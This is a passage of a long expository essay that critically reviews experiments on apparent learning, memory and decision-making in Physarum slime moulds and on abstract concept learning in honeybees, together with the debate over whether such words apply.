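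In 121 trials with hourly spells, 30% of the moulds slowed when one missed spell was due, 20% did so for two, 10% for three and 40% for none. The researchers did not count slowdowns that came slightly early or late. They also tested intervals from 30 to 90 minutes, and some moulds slowed on time at each one. A mould that always slowed an hour after a spell would have mistimed its slowdown at the other intervals.

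The moulds soon stopped slowing. Hours later the researchers gave them a single dry spell, and some slowed again an hour after it, although a single spell can't indicate a rhythm. The share that did so was 63% after the shortest wait and 33% after the longest. Saigusa and colleagues considered calling this recall but were unsure, because it happened only with hourly spells, not with spells 40 or 80 minutes apart.

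Their explanation relies on the many chemical processes in the cell that run in cycles, with periods from a second to a day, so the mould doesn't need to store a list of times. These processes are like runners circling a track, each at a fixed speed, and every dry spell pulls each runner part of the way towards the same point. Runners who take an hour per lap are near that point again when the next hourly spell comes, so after three spells they are bunched together, while most of the others are still scattered. When the spells stop, the bunch keeps passing the point once an hour, and in the model the mould slows down each time.

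The bunched oscillators then drift apart, like runners with different lap times. If three runners who take 55, 60 and 65 minutes per lap are together at the last dry spell, they finish their next lap within ten minutes of one another. They finish their third at 165, 180 and 195 minutes, which is too spread out to slow the mould noticeably. However, the model has many oscillators at each exact frequency, and those stay together for much longer. The mould's speed therefore looks normal while the oscillators within each group are still in step, and one more dry spell can bring the groups back into step with one another.

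The oscillators in the 2008 model respond only to the dry spells and don't influence one another, unlike the "coupled oscillators" often mentioned in accounts of slime mould behaviour. *Memristive model of amoeba's learning* (2008) describes an electrical circuit that can do something similar. It combines a loop that has a natural rhythm with a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. *Memory models of adaptive behaviour* (2013) adds predictions that experimenters could test. Very mild dry spells should leave no trace, and a mould kept in bad conditions should speed up in time with regular spells of good ones.

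The oscillator account would be hard to defend if moulds also slowed an hour after the last of three irregularly spaced dry spells, because no rhythm would have been present to synchronise the oscillators. Saigusa and colleagues report no control with irregular spacing. Their comparison group of 39 moulds had no series of dry spells beforehand.

Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, tried a similar experiment on a smaller amoeba that has no rhythmic contractions. They gave 21 cells four flashes of blue light, which slows the fluid streaming inside them, with dark gaps of 60 to 100 seconds. When a fifth flash was due but did not come, 19 cells slowed by more than 20%. Some cells also slowed that much before any flashes, five in one undisturbed period and eight in another. The eight that slowed at the second missed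 flash are therefore no evidence of anticipation, but 19 out of 21 at the first is hard to attribute to chance. If the result holds up, a cell can anticipate without *Physarum*'s visible pulsing, though it may still have chemical cycles of the kind that the model assumes.

Saigusa and colleagues compared their finding to the ancient Egyptians' discovery that the Nile flooded at regular intervals, and called it remarkable that a single cell could do such a thing. They also noted that regular changes every hour or so are rare in nature, and took this as a sign that the mould has a general capacity for learning rhythms. Their own model also allows a less exciting reading. If a cell contains cycles of every length, some of them will match any rhythm an experimenter picks, whether or not rhythms ever mattered to its ancestors. Saigusa and colleagues wrote that "we might conclude" the mould had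 a primitive version of brain function. Barone (2008) was more certain in *#71*, an entry in Discover magazine's list of the year's top science stories, writing that the study "clearly shows" it.

### A memory outside the body

A crawling *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime. In 2012 Reid, Tanya Latty, Audrey Dussutour and Madeleine Beekman tested whether the trail helps it to find its way, using a problem that engineers set for robots. They put food behind a U-shaped barrier, so that a mould moving towards the food got stuck inside the U and had to move away from the food to get out. On plain jelly, 23 of 24 moulds reached the food within five days. When the researchers coated the jelly with slime first, so that a fresh trail did not stand out, only 8 of 24 did.

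The simplest mechanism is that the mould avoids its own slime, so it backs out of the U after covering the inside with it. The team also tested this directly by coating one of two paths with slime collected earlier. The moulds almost always took the clean path, and they could tell their own slime from that of other species, according to Origo's *Nincs agya, mégis képes tanulni* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

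In that test the moulds avoided a path they had never taken. An experimenter can therefore give a mould a false record of where it has been by laying down slime, which is strong evidence that the record is on the ground and not in the cell. If moulds still avoided explored ground after someone had cleaned it, chemical avoidance would not be enough to explain their behaviour, and the cell would have to hold some record of its own.

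Reid and his colleagues called the trail an externalised spatial "memory", and the quotation marks are theirs. Walkers who chalk an arrow at each junction use the same method, which works just as well if they forget drawing the arrows. But walkers can also explain what the arrows are for and could use pebbles if they ran out of chalk, and nobody has shown anything like that in the mould.

### Getting used to quinine, caffeine and salt

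People who move in next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to a harmless stimulus through repetition rather than fatigue. Psychologists usually class it as the simplest kind of learning. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, describes a 2016 experiment in which Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Dussutour tested *Physarum* for habituation. To reach food, the moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly containing quinine, a bitter substance that normally repels them. Their aversion faded over five days of exposure. The same thing happened with caffeine, and the aversion came back after a break.

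Moulds that had got used to quinine still recoiled from caffeine, and vice versa. According to the review, this rules out fatigue and a general dulling of the senses, because either would have weakened the reaction to both substances.

The mould may have absorbed the repellent rather than learned to ignore it, and both explanations predict the main results of the 2016 experiment equally well. If a mould avoids quinine because there is more of it outside than inside, a mould full of quinine will cross the bridge readily. It will still avoid caffeine, and it will avoid quinine again once it has got rid of what it absorbed.

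In a 2019 study led by Aurèle Boussard, Dussutour's group habituated slime moulds to salt and found that they took up sodium throughout the training. The moulds kept the sodium through a month of dormancy and were still habituated afterwards. Untrained moulds that were forced to absorb sodium for two hours behaved as if they had been trained. The team described the absorbed salt as a "circulating memory".

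Salt uptake could also explain how one mould can pass its habituation to another, as Vogel and Dussutour reported in late 2016. They trained about 2,000 moulds to cross salty bridges, while a similar number crossed plain ones, and then let moulds from the two groups fuse. The mixed pairs crossed salt as fast as pairs in which both moulds had been trained. When the researchers separated mixed pairs after three hours, the untrained moulds were habituated too, but after only one hour they were not. By the third hour a vein had formed between the moulds, and salt could have travelled through it.

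Salt uptake doesn't easily explain why one trained mould was enough to habituate a group of three or four fused moulds. If one mould shares its salt with three others, each should end up with about a quarter as much and be only partly habituated, yet the fused moulds crossed as fast as fully trained ones. Perhaps a small amount of salt is enough, or perhaps something else passes through the vein. The clearest way to rule out salt uptake as the explanation would be to habituate moulds to something they can't absorb, such as light or vibration.

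Researchers are still working on the mechanism of habituation. In August 2026, Nishi, Tero and colleagues, including Nakagaki, published a model of it in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*.

### A third option changes the choice

The economists' standard of consistent choice also requires that irrelevant options make no difference. A diner who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad on hearing that the kitchen also has stew. Latty and Beekman tested this in 2011 by offering *Physarum* patches of oat food, some of them under light, which the mould avoids. It chose a 5% oat mixture in the light about as often as a 3% mixture in the dark. When the researchers added a 1% mixture in the dark, the mould chose the 3% patch far more often than the 5% one, although the new patch was worse than the 3% one and should not have mattered.

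The mould failed the economists' standard, but its choices were far from random. It passed another test of consistency, because its preferences between pairs of foods formed an orderly ranking.

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) point out in *Decision-making without a brain* that humans, starlings, honeybees and grey jays make the same kind of mistake. Shops exploit it by putting a poor-value item next to the one they want to sell. Psychologists have often explained such mistakes by how brains handle information, but the mould makes them without a brain. The mistakes suggest that the mould compares options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value, though they don't show that it does so by thinking.

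One simple proposed mechanism is positive feedback. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, note that the mould quickly builds connections to food, which last even when conditions change. Given several identical patches, it usually ends up on just one. An early lead for one patch therefore grows, and the size of that lead depends on how many other patches are competing for the same body. They contrast this with ants that recruit nestmates one at a time, where the feedback is weak and preferences stay stable as the number of options increases.

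Feedback explains why the number of options matters, but it is less clear why adding a poor patch in the dark should favour the better dark patch over the one in the light. An experimenter could test this by adding a poor patch in the light instead. If the moulds then shifted towards the 5% food, the kind of option would matter as well as the number, and feedback alone would not explain their choices.

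### The two-armed bandit

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues gave *Physarum* a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays better. The gambler must divide the coins between finding out and playing the machine that seems better. The team placed 0.025 grams of mould between two arms, each a row of 31 one-millimetre blocks of jelly, some containing oats and the others blank. The mould could spread along both arms, and the researchers counted an arm as chosen when the mould reached its far end first.

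When the arms were equally good, the moulds explored both equally. When one had 8 food blocks and the other 4, the great majority reached the end of the better arm first. They also did better than chance with 16 blocks against 8 and 16 against 11, and when the blocks were placed at random. In the hardest version, both arms had eight blocks of varying strength, and one arm had twice as much oat in total. When the food was evenly spaced, the moulds typically explored about 7 blocks on each arm before committing to one. When it was scattered, they explored 11 or 12.

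The researchers then compared the moulds' movements with ten possible rules. These ranged from "keep going the same way" to the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the best possible play in problems of this kind. The rule that fitted best was

chance of moving right next = R ÷ (R + L),

where R and L are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, each plus one so that the mould starts with even chances. After three finds on the right and one on the left, the chance of moving right is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%.

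This rule works well, but its weakness is that it ignores blank blocks. Suppose a mould has found 5 food blocks among 20 on the right and 4 among 5 on the left. The left arm looks more than three times as rich, but the rule gives the right arm a chance of 6 ÷ 11, or 55%. A careful gambler would favour the left arm. Reid and colleagues note that people play imperfectly too, and tend to go on switching between machines when they would earn more by staying with the better one.

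A probabilistic rule also allows identical moulds to choose differently. Dussutour has seen this in pieces cut from a single mould. One will pick option A and another option B, she says in a Guardian passage quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Slime Smarts* (2026). This variation doesn't show that a piece has preferences of its own.

An obvious, simpler explanation is that the moulds smelled the food and moved towards it. A smell rule was one of the ten that Reid and colleagues tested, and it fitted poorly, but it covered only food in the next block. It did not cover a scent that had spread along the whole richer arm. The team designed the arms to limit spreading, but the experiments lasted up to two days, which may have given the scent time to spread. Measuring the oat chemicals in the blank blocks would help to settle this.

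Reid and colleagues write that the mould "compares the relative qualities of multiple options". They also say it could follow the rule locally, if each part of the cell became more active where it had found food. They suggest that parts of the cell that sense food pulse faster and make their neighbours pulse faster too, which draws fluid towards the food. The two arms would then compete for the body as tubes compete for flow in the maze, without any part of the cell comparing the arms. Each mould took the test only once, so the experiment doesn't show learning from one test to the next. The researchers attribute the mould's skill to evolution.

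### How a trapped mould gets out

Most of these experiments record what the mould chose but not the mechanics behind the choice. Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2025) filmed those mechanics in *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*. They shone blue light on a plate of jelly, leaving dark gaps in the shape of a hexagon, square, triangle, star or zigzag diamond, and put a small piece of mould in each gap. The light was dim enough that the mould could still cross it, and the plate contained no food.

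The 32 moulds filled their traps, then pushed small protrusions into the light all around the edge and withdrew nearly all of them. In the hexagon that the team analysed most closely, this lasted about an hour and a half. Each mould then moved much of its body out in one direction, close to the longest line that fits inside the shape. Moulds also left along the longest line in nearly circular traps, so corners do not explain this direction.

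While the mould in the hexagon was exploring, the waves of squeezing that pump its fluid kept changing their main direction. The direction settled about 20 minutes before the escape, and the mould left that way. The researchers calculated which patterns of squeezing would waste the least energy on pushing fluid back and forth. These patterns depend on the shape of the mould's network, and a large hole in the network shifted the best direction towards the one the mould took. The researchers had to combine two of the calculated patterns to get a good match, which makes the match a little less impressive.

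On this account, the mould's "decision" is a change from many competing waves to one that lasts long enough to move the body. The steady wave may accompany the choice without causing it. If experimenters could impose a wave in another direction, perhaps with pulses of light, and the mould still left along the longest line, the explanation would be wrong.

The study appeared in *PRX Life* in 2026, and Cockerill (2026) reported it that June in *Physicists Discover How Slime Mold 'Makes Decisions' Without a Brain*. Cockerill warned that "decision-making" here means something quite different from what it means in animal studies. Schick and colleagues define it as selecting one action among alternatives, which a thermostat also does. They call the final route optimal in the sense that it optimises pumping. The plate held no food, so the experiment can't show whether the mould's preferences are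 consistent, or whether the long route served it better than a short one.

### The quarrel over words

On 8 September 2026 the Guardian published a long report by Samanth Subramanian, headlined "'This is dangerous': slime moulds and the bitter debate over the nature of intelligence" (Improbable Research, *Slime Molds and a double Prize winner*, 2026). Other outlets soon summarised it, including Science and Culture Today, which opposes materialism and wrongly claimed that the mould can solve a travelling-salesman problem that has baffled computers.

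The bitterness began with a dispute over plants, in 2007 or earlier. Some botanists had started to call their field "plant neurobiology", on the grounds that plants send electrical signals and process information. In a letter to Trends in Plant Science, 36 biologists replied that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that the new field "does not add to our understanding of plant physiology, plant cell biology or signaling". Science and Culture Today, citing Subramanian, reports that one of the signatories later called the letter "the last serious confrontation between the scientific community and the nuthouse on these issues".

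Researchers on the other side now use the name basal cognition for the study of the simplest forms of sensing, memory and decision-making in living things without neurons. Pamela Lyon, a philosopher at the University of Adelaide, takes what she calls a "biogenic" approach, which starts from what any living thing must do to survive and treats human thought as a late and elaborate case. She told Subramanian that a Copernican revolution was coming, and that people had for too long regarded themselves as "the crown of creation" because of their intelligence.

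The biologist Michael Levin believes all living cells are cognitive, and says he regularly gets hate mail for it. In the IAI TV interview *Michael Levin*, he calls the idea that only brains can remember and learn "just an assumption, not an established scientific fact". His case is partly practical, because he wants to repair birth defects and injuries by giving groups of cells goals instead of managing every molecule. He also says his group has found memory and learning in cells and tissues by testing them as a psychologist would test an animal.

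The zoologist Alex Kacelnik, whose work with starlings showed how an animal can behave rationally without reasoning, objects to applying the words "intelligence", "learning" and "memory" to slime moulds. Origo reports his view that this usage deprives the words of meaning and leaves the underlying physics and chemistry unexplained. Exame's *Fungos mucilaginosos 'sem cérebro' desafiam o que se sabe sobre inteligência* (2026), a Brazilian account of the same report, adds that he thinks "cognition" has a specific meaning, which careless use would blur. The critics mostly accept the experimenters' observations of the mould's behaviour.

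How much meaning the words have lost depends on how they are defined. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* extends "learning" to single cells by defining it as a change of internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in behaviour towards the same stimulus. A towel that has soaked up one spill soaks up less of the next, so it would meet this definition if not for the word "appropriate", which implies that the change should be good for something. The mould plausibly meets that condition, since it gets to the food.

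Kacelnik's point about chemistry is strongest for anticipation. Saigusa and colleagues wrote that the substances in their oscillators "are not specified and might be any chemicals", and Origo says nobody has yet worked out how the mould keeps time. The point is much weaker for salt, where Dussutour's group measured the substance and showed that absorbing it was enough to produce what they called learning. Using that word did not stop them from looking for the chemistry. It may even have helped, because psychologists' definition of habituation excludes fatigue, which gave the 2016 team a reason to test quinine against caffeine.

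Lyon's side can also say that animals don't meet the stricter standard. *Habituation as optimal filtering* says that habituation may have no single mechanism. Even in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which is commonly used to study it, the process is far more complex than researchers first thought. If "habituation" had to refer to one kind of machinery, it might not apply to all animals, let alone to moulds. The mould has a good claim to the word if it refers to a pattern of behaviour, but then the word doesn't describe what happened inside the mould, which is why Kacelnik would rather hear about the chemistry.

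Researchers have used physics to argue both for and against cognition in slime moulds. Solé and Pla-Mauri used a least-action principle to argue that the mould's tube-building is not an intrinsic cognitive faculty. *On Having No Head*, a 2016 review that argues for cognition throughout the living world, had already cited the same kind of principle in *Physarum* as a "base case" for understanding goal-directed activity. Nakagaki seems reluctant to take a side. In an essay for Times Higher Education, he observed that biologists often label purely physical phenomena "functions". He also hoped that the Japanese insult "one-cellular", for a person of little intelligence, might become less insulting.

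Researchers could learn more about whether the mould has concepts by testing it on things it never met in training. The switch from quinine to caffeine comes closest to such a test. A mould with some concept of a harmless nasty taste might have crossed the caffeine bridge more readily after five days of quinine, but the moulds reacted to caffeine as if they had learned nothing.

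## Honeybees and the relation of sameness

Honeybees apply what they learn to new material much more readily than the moulds did. In April 2001 a team led by Martin Giurfa, then at the Free University of Berlin, reported in Nature that bees trained to match colours could then match striped patterns they had never seen.

The team used a Y-shaped maze. A bee flew in through a hole at the foot of the Y, where she passed a sample, such as a blue disc. Further in she could see both arms, one marked with a blue disc and the other with a yellow one. The arm that matched the sample contained sugar water. The sample changed during training and the matching disc switched sides at random, so a bee that always chose blue, or always turned left, would be right only about half the time. Psychologists call this task delayed matching to sample, because the sample is out of sight when the animal chooses.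 They had already given it to monkeys, dolphins and pigeons.

Another group of bees trained on black-and-white stripes, vertical or horizontal. After 60 trials the researchers swapped the materials, so that the colour group saw stripes and the stripe group saw colours. Neither arm held a reward in this transfer test, so the bees could not learn the answer during it. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) puts the bees' average at about 75% correct, with both familiar and new material. If the colour-trained bees had been guessing, they would have done this well on the stripes less than once in 2,000 attempts, according to figures in Lee's *same difference*, a news item for The Scientist. Matching is still hard for bees, which had 60 trials of training here but can learn a single rewarded colour or scent in about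 three.

Zhang (2006), a member of the team, writes in *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* that the group ran the experiments in Canberra and Berlin at the same time and got the same results. Bees that had learned to match scents could also match colours straight away. Other bees learned the opposite task, in which the reward was in the arm that differed from the sample, and they too transferred what they had learned from colours to stripes and from stripes to colours.

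A bee could pass the training by memorising two routines: go to blue after blue, and go to yellow after yellow. These routines would not help when the sample is a set of vertical stripes. The bee then needs a more general rule, which Menzel and Giurfa (2006), in *Dimensions of Cognition in an Insect, the Honeybee*, describe as choosing whatever the sample was. The team therefore took transfer as evidence of a concept. Transfer from scents to colours seemed especially strong evidence, because a smell and a colour share no visible feature.

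The bees could do this only over a short delay. Giurfa (2021) reports in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* that when researchers lengthened the flight between the sample and the choice, the bees' memory of the sample lasted about five seconds.

### Above, below and different

Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa (2010), in *Conceptualization of above and below relationships by an insect*, tested whether bees could learn a spatial relation. Each display had two shapes. One, such as a cross or a horizontal bar, stayed the same throughout, while the other varied and appeared either above or below it. Some bees found sugar water when the varying shape was above and bitter quinine solution when it was below, and for other bees this was reversed. Both groups then chose correctly when the varying shape was one they had not seen before.

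Two years later, Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and colleagues trained bees to use two relations at once (*Simultaneous mastering of two abstract concepts by the miniature brain of bees*, 2012). Each display now had two images, one above the other or side by side, with a feeder between them. The images kept changing, but each bee always found sugar at the same arrangement. After 30 training runs, the bees chose that arrangement even when both images were new.

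During training, the two rewarded images had always been different. To find out whether the bees had noticed, the researchers offered them two displays in the rewarded arrangement, one with two different images and one with the same image twice. The bees ignored the identical pair. In another test, one display had the right arrangement but identical images, while the other had different images in the wrong arrangement. The bees showed no preference.

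Two separate preferences that add up are enough to explain these results. The bees need not have combined two concepts into one thought, "different and one above the other". Suppose that a display earns one point for the right layout and one point for having different images. The bee prefers a display with both, which scores 2, to a display that scores 1. When each display has only one of the two, both score 1 and the bee has no reason to prefer either.

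The word "above" also overstates the spatial relation the bees had to learn. They had to tell a stacked pair from a side-by-side pair, which doesn't require knowing which image is on top. A stacked pair is taller than it is wide, and bees are good at learning the orientation of patterns, so the experimenters had to exclude simple cues like this one. Giurfa says that most of the concept experiments did exclude low-level cues.

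### What the results were taken to show about brains

Karl von Frisch wrote in 1962 that the brain of a bee "is not made for thinking" (quoted in Giurfa, 2025, *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*). That view made the 2001 paper startling. Lee described its results as "cognitive performances thought to occur only in vertebrates". In her Scientific American article *Brainy Bees Think Abstractly*, Wong quoted the team's conclusion that higher cognitive functions "are not a privilege of the vertebrates". She also wrote that the bees headed straight for the matching pattern, without mentioning that about one choice in four was wrong.

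The claims grew when the French research agency CNRS (2012) announced, in *Insects master abstract concepts*, that concepts can form without language and without a large mammalian brain. It added that people had long thought such concepts were unique to humans and certain primates. This overstates the surprise, since Wong's 2001 article had already listed pigeons and dolphins among the animals capable of abstract thinking.

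In *Bee brains challenge view that larger brains are superior at understanding conceptual relationships* (Phys.org, 2013), Giurfa said that if a brain of 950,000 neurons can do this, the frontier between humans and other animals "does not reside there". Scientific American reported that Aurore Avarguès-Weber went further, suggesting that this kind of abstract cognition is far older than the large mammalian brain. The experiments don't show this, because bees and mammals may have evolved the ability separately, as birds and bats evolved wings.

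The point about language and brain size follows if the bees do have a concept. Two papers published within weeks of each other in 2018 made that harder to assume.

### Matching without comparing

Cope and colleagues built a computer model of the mushroom bodies, structures in the bee's brain filled with neurons called Kenyon cells. They relied on the known fact that these cells respond more weakly, by up to half, when a bee meets the same stimulus a second time, even without reward or punishment.

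This alone is nearly enough to solve the matching task. Let the response to a new stimulus be 1 and the response to a repeated one 0.7, which is the reduction used in the model. The sample at the entrance weakens the response to whichever option matches it:

| Sample at the entrance | Responses in the maze | Weaker response | Matching arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue 0.7, yellow 1 | Blue | Blue |
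| Yellow | Blue 1, yellow 0.7 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Vertical stripes, never seen in training | Vertical 0.7, horizontal 1 | Vertical | Vertical |

A bee that approaches whichever option evokes the weaker response gets every row right, including the transfer test. Nothing in her brain compares the sample with the two options or represents the fact that two things are alike. She doesn't need to remember that the sample was blue. It is enough that the cells that respond to blue respond a little less for a while after she sees it. A bee that approaches the option evoking the stronger response passes the non-matching task in the same way.

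The bee still has to learn which response to approach. In the model, Kenyon cells excite two groups of output neurons, "go" and "no-go", and the bee enters an arm when "go" is ahead. A few inhibitory neurons add up the activity of many Kenyon cells and fire only if the total is high. A new stimulus sets them off and a repeated one doesn't. They act as a brake on both output groups, and training changes the strength of the brake on "go" by

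change = −0.03 × (reward − 2/3),

where the reward is 1 if the bee finds sugar and 0 if she doesn't. The change happens only after she has chosen the new stimulus, because otherwise the inhibitory neurons are silent. In the matching task the new stimulus is always wrong, so each such mistake adds 0.02 to the brake. In the non-matching task it is always right, and each success takes 0.01 off.

Suppose the excitatory connections all have a strength of 1 and both brakes start at 0.5. A new stimulus then gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both "go" and "no-go", so the bee is as likely to enter as to turn away. After five mistakes in the matching task, the brake on "go" is 0.6. A new stimulus now gives 0.4 for "go" and 0.5 for "no-go", so the bee turns away. A repeated stimulus gives 0.7 for both, because the brakes are off, so she is still willing to enter that arm. Since the inhibitory neurons respond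 to the total activity and not to any particular colour, her learned avoidance of new stimuli applies immediately to stripes. It would also apply to smells if the same neurons receive signals from both senses. The transfer from scents to colours, which looked like the best evidence for an abstract idea, would then be no harder to explain than the transfer from colours to stripes.

The simulated bees improved over 60 trials much as the real ones had, and they passed the transfer tests. When the researchers froze learning at the inhibitory connections, transfer disappeared. The same network could also learn ordinary associations between scents and sugar.

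This shows that a bee could match without comparing, but it is much less certain that bees do match this way. Cope and colleagues tuned the threshold so that only new stimuli would trigger the inhibitory neurons, and the role they give these neurons is a proposal. Fruit flies have neurons that clearly detect novelty, but nobody had found any in bees when the paper came out. Cope and colleagues also say the weakened response lasts several minutes, whereas the bees' memory for the sample lasts about five seconds. If the weakened response were the whole explanation, bees should manage much longer delays.

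An experiment from 2005 is harder to explain with the model. Zhang describes how bees flew down a tunnel past two patterns, half a metre apart, and then had to pick the one they had passed first. They were right 73% of the time, and about 65% of the time with patterns that were new to them. Other bees learned to pick the second pattern instead. The bees had already seen both patterns when they had to choose, so in the model both responses would fall to 0.7 and the bees could only guess. A small change to the model may account for the result. If the response recovers gradually, the pattern seen last will evoke the weaker response, and a bee that has learned to approach the weaker one will choose the second pattern.

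Bees have also matched photographs by type and displays by the number of items in them. After seeing one landscape, for example, they chose a picture of a different landscape. A weakened response can help in these tasks only to the extent that two different pictures excite the same cells.

### Looking only at the lower shape

The above/below task also has a shortcut, and film shows bees that seem to be taking it. In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) repeated the 2010 experiment with cameras above the maze. They recorded 46 hours of flight and watched it at an eighth of normal speed.

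After entering an arm, the bees went first to the lower of the two shapes in 64% of cases, to the upper shape in 14%, and straight to a feeder in the rest. Their second stop was usually a feeder, so they often did not examine the upper shape.

A bee can solve this task by looking only at the lower shape, because the cross was in every display. If the reward goes with "shape above cross", the lower shape in the correct arm is always the cross, and if it goes with "shape below cross", it never is. The bee can therefore enter either arm, check whether the lower shape is the cross, and stay or leave. She needs to recognise one familiar shape, and she can ignore where it stands in relation to the other. The same method works in the transfer test, because only the other shape is new.

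The original team reported that all their bees learned the task, but only 11 of the 19 bees that Guiraud and colleagues included in their results did. Those 11 chose correctly in about two-thirds of their last ten trials. When they entered a wrong arm, they left without trying its feeder 19% of the time, compared with 6% for the bees that failed to learn.

The film shows where the bees flew but not how they interpreted what they saw. The bees that failed also went to the lower shape first, so the habit can't by itself explain success. Bees that learned as well as those of 2010 may have used a better method, as perhaps one bee in the new study did. In nine of her last ten visits, she chose the correct arm while still in the central chamber, before inspecting either display at close range, as a bee that had grasped the relation might.

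The filming also revealed a flaw in the older apparatus. In a pilot study, two bees brushed the feeders with their antennae as they flew past, which would have let them taste what was inside. The contact was too brief to notice without slow motion. Guiraud and colleagues redesigned the feeders. This objection does not apply to the 2010 transfer tests, because they offered no reward to taste.

The shortcut would not work in the 2012 experiment, because both images changed and there was no constant cross to look for. But it shows that using new stimuli can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because its strength depends on which part of the stimulus is new. *Approach Direction Prior to Landing Explains Patterns of Colour Learning in Bees*, a 2021 study, similarly argues that what bees learn about colour depends heavily on how they see the target as they fly in, and that researchers should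 rule out such explanations before proposing cognitive ones.

### What counts as having a concept

Giurfa argues in his 2021 review that bees meet the same experimental criteria that psychologists use for vertebrates. They choose by a relation and not by particular colours or shapes, and, most importantly for Giurfa, they apply the relation to things they have never encountered. He concludes that it is right to say that bees use concepts, "irrespective of the nature of their conceptual knowledge". I think his appeal to fairness is strong, because if passing a test is enough to say that pigeons use concepts, it should be enough for bees.

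In fairness, pigeons may have been taking a shortcut too. Guiraud and colleagues would like to see the same analysis for pigeons, baboons and chimpanzees, and for people who have to work out the task without instructions.

Giurfa has a good answer to some critics who suggested that bees match in the maze only because they tend to stick to one kind of flower when foraging. Bees stick to flowers where they have found food, but the sample at the entrance never carried any. The habit also can't explain why bees learn to choose the option that differs from the sample.

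His broader argument is less secure. He says that simple associative learning can't explain transfer because it ties a response to a particular stimulus. That is true of a link between blue and sugar, but the network of Cope and colleagues learns a link between novelty and turning away, and any stimulus can be novel. Giurfa welcomes the model in the same review as a sign that a simple circuit can account for learning about sameness. He treats it as an explanation of how bees have the concept, not as a reason to deny that they have it.

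Cope and colleagues take a position between these views. They call what their network does a "rather limited form of concept learning", and they question whether learning an abstract concept has to be a higher process at all. If it doesn't, Morgan's canon gives little guidance, because applying it requires a clear ranking of higher and lower processes.

The philosopher Gareth Evans set a stricter standard for concepts in 1982, when he argued that a thinker must be able to recombine them freely. Someone who can think that the cup is blue and that the door is open must also be able to think that the door is blue. By this standard, a creature with a concept of sameness should be able to use it for more than picking the matching arm, such as looking for sameness on one occasion and difference on the next, or combining sameness with other relations it has learned separately.

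The 2001 experiment didn't test whether one bee could learn both rules, since one set of bees learned to match and another learned not to. A harder version would train the same bee to match when a light is green and to choose the odd one out when it is red, and then change the materials. The current network would fail because it stores what it learns in the strength of a single inhibitory signal, which can't be high for green and low for red. Psychologists also use a demanding test in which an animal learns "same" and "different" together, with a large set of pictures. Monkeys and pigeons needed hundreds of trials, and Cope and colleagues doubt that a bee would live long enough to finish.

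Bees failed the closest thing to a test of recombination. Menzel and Giurfa describe a 2004 experiment in which bees learned that pattern A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. The bees then had to choose between B and D, a pair they had never seen. An animal that could combine "B beats C" and "C beats D" would choose B, but the bees had no preference. They may simply have lacked the memory for it, since they couldn't learn the four pairs when the researchers mixed them up in short blocks.

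Failure on a transfer test can also be hard to interpret. In *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2014) trained bees to choose the larger or the smaller of two yellow shapes, with sides from 1 to 6 cm. The bees then chose correctly between blue stars about 62% of the time, but did no better than chance with violet stars. They probably had trouble seeing the violet stars, which barely stood out from the background to the bee's green receptor, which bees use to see edges. This explanation is more plausible than a concept of size that applies only to blue things.

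The success with blue stars is also open to doubt. The test stars measured 2.5 and 4.5 cm. Bees trained to choose the smaller shape had found sugar 80% and 60% of the time at the training sizes on either side of 2.5 cm, but 40% and 20% of the time at those on either side of 4.5 cm. A bee could therefore have chosen the star closer in size to the shapes that had been rewarded more often, without comparing the two stars. Avarguès-Weber and her co-authors raised this possibility but thought it unlikely.

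Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, argue that researchers must know the animals' strategy and the details of the test before they can say which species learn abstract concepts. Research on bees has been moving toward studying these strategies. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025) tracked bumblebees frame by frame as they told a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and showed that they inspected the patterns one after another before landing.

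In his 2025 review, Giurfa still presents sameness as a rule that bees learn. But he concedes that when bees sort pictures into categories, they may only be linking sugar with the neurons that detect a particular feature, such as the slope of a line. He reserves the stronger claim, that bees learn a rule, for relations such as sameness, which can hold between any objects.

The same review describes bees that walk on a floating ball in front of projected images and learn to tell virtual objects apart. In 2013 Giurfa had said he hoped to record from the brains of tethered bees while they solved conceptual problems. Such a recording during a matching task could show whether a bee has inhibitory neurons that fire for a new pattern but not for a repeated one.

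## Honeybees, counting and zero

"Fewer" is a relation, like sameness, so a bee that has grasped it should be able to apply it to numbers it has never seen, including zero. Scarlett Howard, then a PhD student at RMIT University in Melbourne, tested this with Aurore Avarguès-Weber, Adrian Dyer and two other colleagues. They reported in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (Science, 2018) that bees rank zero below one.

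Researchers already had some evidence that bees could count. In 1995 Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained bees to fly past a row of tents to a feeder. When the researchers changed the number of tents, some bees landed too early or too late. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, a 2009 study, bees saw a few items at the start of a maze and then picked the display with the same number. In both kinds of task, the limit seemed to be about four.

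### The blank card

Howard's team used white cards with up to six black shapes. Ten bees found sugar water at whichever of two cards had fewer shapes, and bitter quinine solution at the other. Another ten had to pick the card with more. The team kept changing the shapes and their number, and trained each bee until it chose correctly at least 80% of the time. They then tested the bees without a reward.

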